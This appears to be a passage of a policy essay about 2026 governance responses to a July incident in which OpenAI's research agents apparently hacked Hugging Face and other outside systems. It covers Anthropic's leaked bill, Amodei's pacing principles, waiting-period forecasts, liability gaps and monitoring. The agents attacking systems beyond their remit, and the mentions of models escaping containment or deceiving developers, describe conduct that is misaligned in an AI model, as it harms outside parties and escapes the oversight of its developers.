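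The threshold for blocking a model was also high. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026), the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The Hugging Face attack caused far less harm than that. To block the model responsible, officials would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen, which is difficult when the only evidence is a near miss.

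Hashim also credits the draft with some improvements on the FRONTIER Act, including better security rules and provisions for models that escape containment. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reports that public criticism had led Anthropic to promise by 20 October to revise the draft. The company's head of federal affairs said the language on overriding state laws was "not precise enough".

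Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published 45 days after the leak, set out five principles for a law covering companies at or near the frontier of AI. It would require:

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release
- testing by the government or licensed outsiders, with the power to block a model
- evaluators who work inside each company
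- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a much more capable model to help build the next one
- limits on training or using models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities

These principles differ from the leaked draft on the points that had caused most of the anger.

| Question | Leaked draft | Principles of 30 November |
|---|---|---|
| Who can evaluate a model? | Evaluators who certify themselves | The government or licensed outsiders |
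| How could a dangerous model be stopped? | The Commerce Department would have to win in court | Mandatory tests would come with the power to block release or internal training |
| Could states pass stricter laws? | Mostly not, for the most advanced AI | Yes, in most areas |

The principles are not yet a bill, and the power to block a model could be strong or nearly useless depending on what the government has to prove. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, published in the conservative magazine National Review, Terry (2026) reports an unfavourable reception outside Anthropic. Congress had not passed such a law when Amodei asked for one.

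### How much time Anthropic's delay buys

Amodei also announced that Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model from November until at least January to improve security and alignment. No incident prompted the delay. After training any model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making future models more capable. The company has also moved more than 100 additional technical staff to safety and security work, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

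The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, estimated that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Such a small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay and its rivals can keep training. The extra weeks could still help Anthropic make its next model safer.

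A waiting period would do more, since it would apply to each new generation of models. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126. The delays are short because researchers could keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In his September essay, Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, so even the 60-day wait would provide only about a sixth to a third of that time. These estimates depend on assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, which nobody can check yet.

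The critics most worried about the AI race were unimpressed. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had compared the September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading the new offer, Häggström changed the lower speed to 85, a much smaller slowdown.

Lifland would prefer to pause AI research as soon as possible, use the pause to show China that America is serious, and then negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, development would resume as slowly as the race allowed. Lifland believes that making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so a domestic slowdown could not be enough. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. Much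 of this dispute is about how long the safety work will take. If it takes only a year or two, a slowdown by American companies might provide most of that time.

### Left behind, or wisely restrained?

Amodei had predicted in June that governments would be too slow, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. What followed mostly fits his prediction. Congress passed no frontier safety law in the 132 days after OpenAI's admission. Over the same period, the length of task that AI can complete would have more than doubled at METR's current estimate of the doubling time.

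The vice president defended the Trump administration's choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them, according to *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026). David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. There is a reasonable case for this approach. The accord came 70 days after OpenAI's admission, while the EU's AI Act took more than three years from proposal to entry into force. Companies can also revise a voluntary standard within weeks if it proves wrong.

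However, the six companies agreed to the accord quickly largely because it required so little. A company that skipped an audit to release a model before its rivals would break a promise but no law. The accord could still be useful as a first draft of a law, because the companies have now publicly accepted outside auditors and so would find it awkward to tell Congress that such audits are impossible.

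In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to letting the companies decide at all. Karpf agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to go public. A slowdown designed by the leader could help keep it in the lead. The leaked draft supports this suspicion, because Anthropic was privately offering lawmakers something weaker than its public warnings seemed to call for.

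Delaying its next model for six weeks is a real risk for Anthropic, since the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But according to Parekh, Anthropic's share price rose by about 8% on the morning of the announcement. Investors may value caution, or they may have doubted that the delay would cost the company much. Either way, Anthropic's motives matter less than who can overrule it. Amodei described the steps as experiments, so the company can end them whenever it likes. Landemore and Tang have proposed a global assembly that would let people outside the companies decide how much danger is acceptable, but it does not yet exist.

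Some people think existing law was already enough, especially the right to sue. Hugging Face could seek damages from OpenAI, and the threat of lawsuits gives every company a reason to secure its tests. Amodei wants to keep this liability in full, even for companies that obey a new safety law, but thinks liability alone is not enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees, arguing that liability doesn't give companies strong enough incentives.

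The July incident shows why. Damages normally reflect the harm that occurred, which was small, rather than the much greater harm a more capable group of agents might have caused. A $10 million award to Hugging Face would hardly affect OpenAI, which was reportedly seeking investment at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Criminal law is also a poor fit, because American hacking law generally requires intent and nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack.

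The newer AI laws have gaps too. California's SB 53 carries penalties of up to $1 million per violation, but it requires developers to report losing control of a model only if that causes death or injury. The law also covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer, though lawyers could argue about whether this incident qualifies. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing on models that are not yet on the market, and an internal research model caused most of the damage in July. Existing law was therefore better suited to compensating the victim than to preventing a repeat.

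### The response on the five tests

People foresaw the danger better than the outcome suggests, but those who did lacked the power to act on it. Members of Congress were drafting a bill before the attack. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' open letter from July, eventually gathered 1,386 signatures. OpenAI staff had noticed warning signs weeks earlier. Basu also cites a New York Times report that executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

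Companies and governments did well at agreeing on small matters. Six fierce competitors signed one document, and two rival governments set up a channel for incidents. The companies, Congress and the two countries did not settle the harder questions, such as who could stop a dangerous model and whether anyone would slow down.

These arrangements were weakest on commitment. Neither the accord nor the agreements with China included a stated penalty for violations, and Anthropic's promises depend on Anthropic choosing to keep them. The company's arrangement with its evaluators is the best of these, because the evaluators might discover a broken promise and make it public. Their freedom to do so would depend on the terms of their access.

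The accord's promises came 17 days after Amodei's first essay, but laws did not follow quickly. Congress could have moved much faster, as Britain's Parliament did once people were dying of COVID-19.

Correction worked best where the public could see what was happening. Critics read Anthropic's draft on a Friday, and the company promised changes within four days. Voters could also respond in the November midterms, which Parekh describes as a "blue wave" for the Democrats. It's hard to know how much AI affected the results, but a new Congress can replace a voluntary accord with a law. People have no comparable way to remove executives at Anthropic or OpenAI whose decisions they dislike.

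The response also fits the view that a warning shot can help but is not enough on its own. Amodei named the incident as one of two reasons for the September essay, and the accord's wording on hacking followed the companies' disclosures. But the incident met few of the conditions that Wilkinson and colleagues consider favourable for lasting rules. Investigators did establish the main causes within weeks, but the known damage fell mostly on American companies, so China had no similar harm to respond to. Trump had dismissed the experts' fears, and no international institution was ready to take charge.

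### Which new mechanisms anyone used

Most of the response relied on old methods, including summits, open letters, leaks to the press and an election. Of the proposed alternatives, independent evaluation had the largest role. METR and Redwood Research investigated the July incident as outside organisations, and Anthropic gave evaluators access. This resembles the private regulators Hadfield and Clark proposed, except that no government licensed the evaluators or set a target for them. Several companies also disclosed their own near misses, much as airline crews do, although no common system required it.

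AI helped with monitoring. A security alert eventually exposed the agents on OpenAI's network, and the company searched records of the models' reasoning with automated monitors to find the causes. Both were tools a company used on its own systems, and neither gave a rival or a foreign government a way to check what OpenAI was doing.

There is no public sign that an AI mediator helped draft the accord, that AI delegates negotiated for the United States or China, or that any government consulted a citizens' assembly or a prediction market before deciding what to do. DAOs had no visible part either. Within two days of Amodei's essay, forecasters published useful estimates of how little time Anthropic's measures would gain, but they worked outside government, and no official was required to respond to their estimates.
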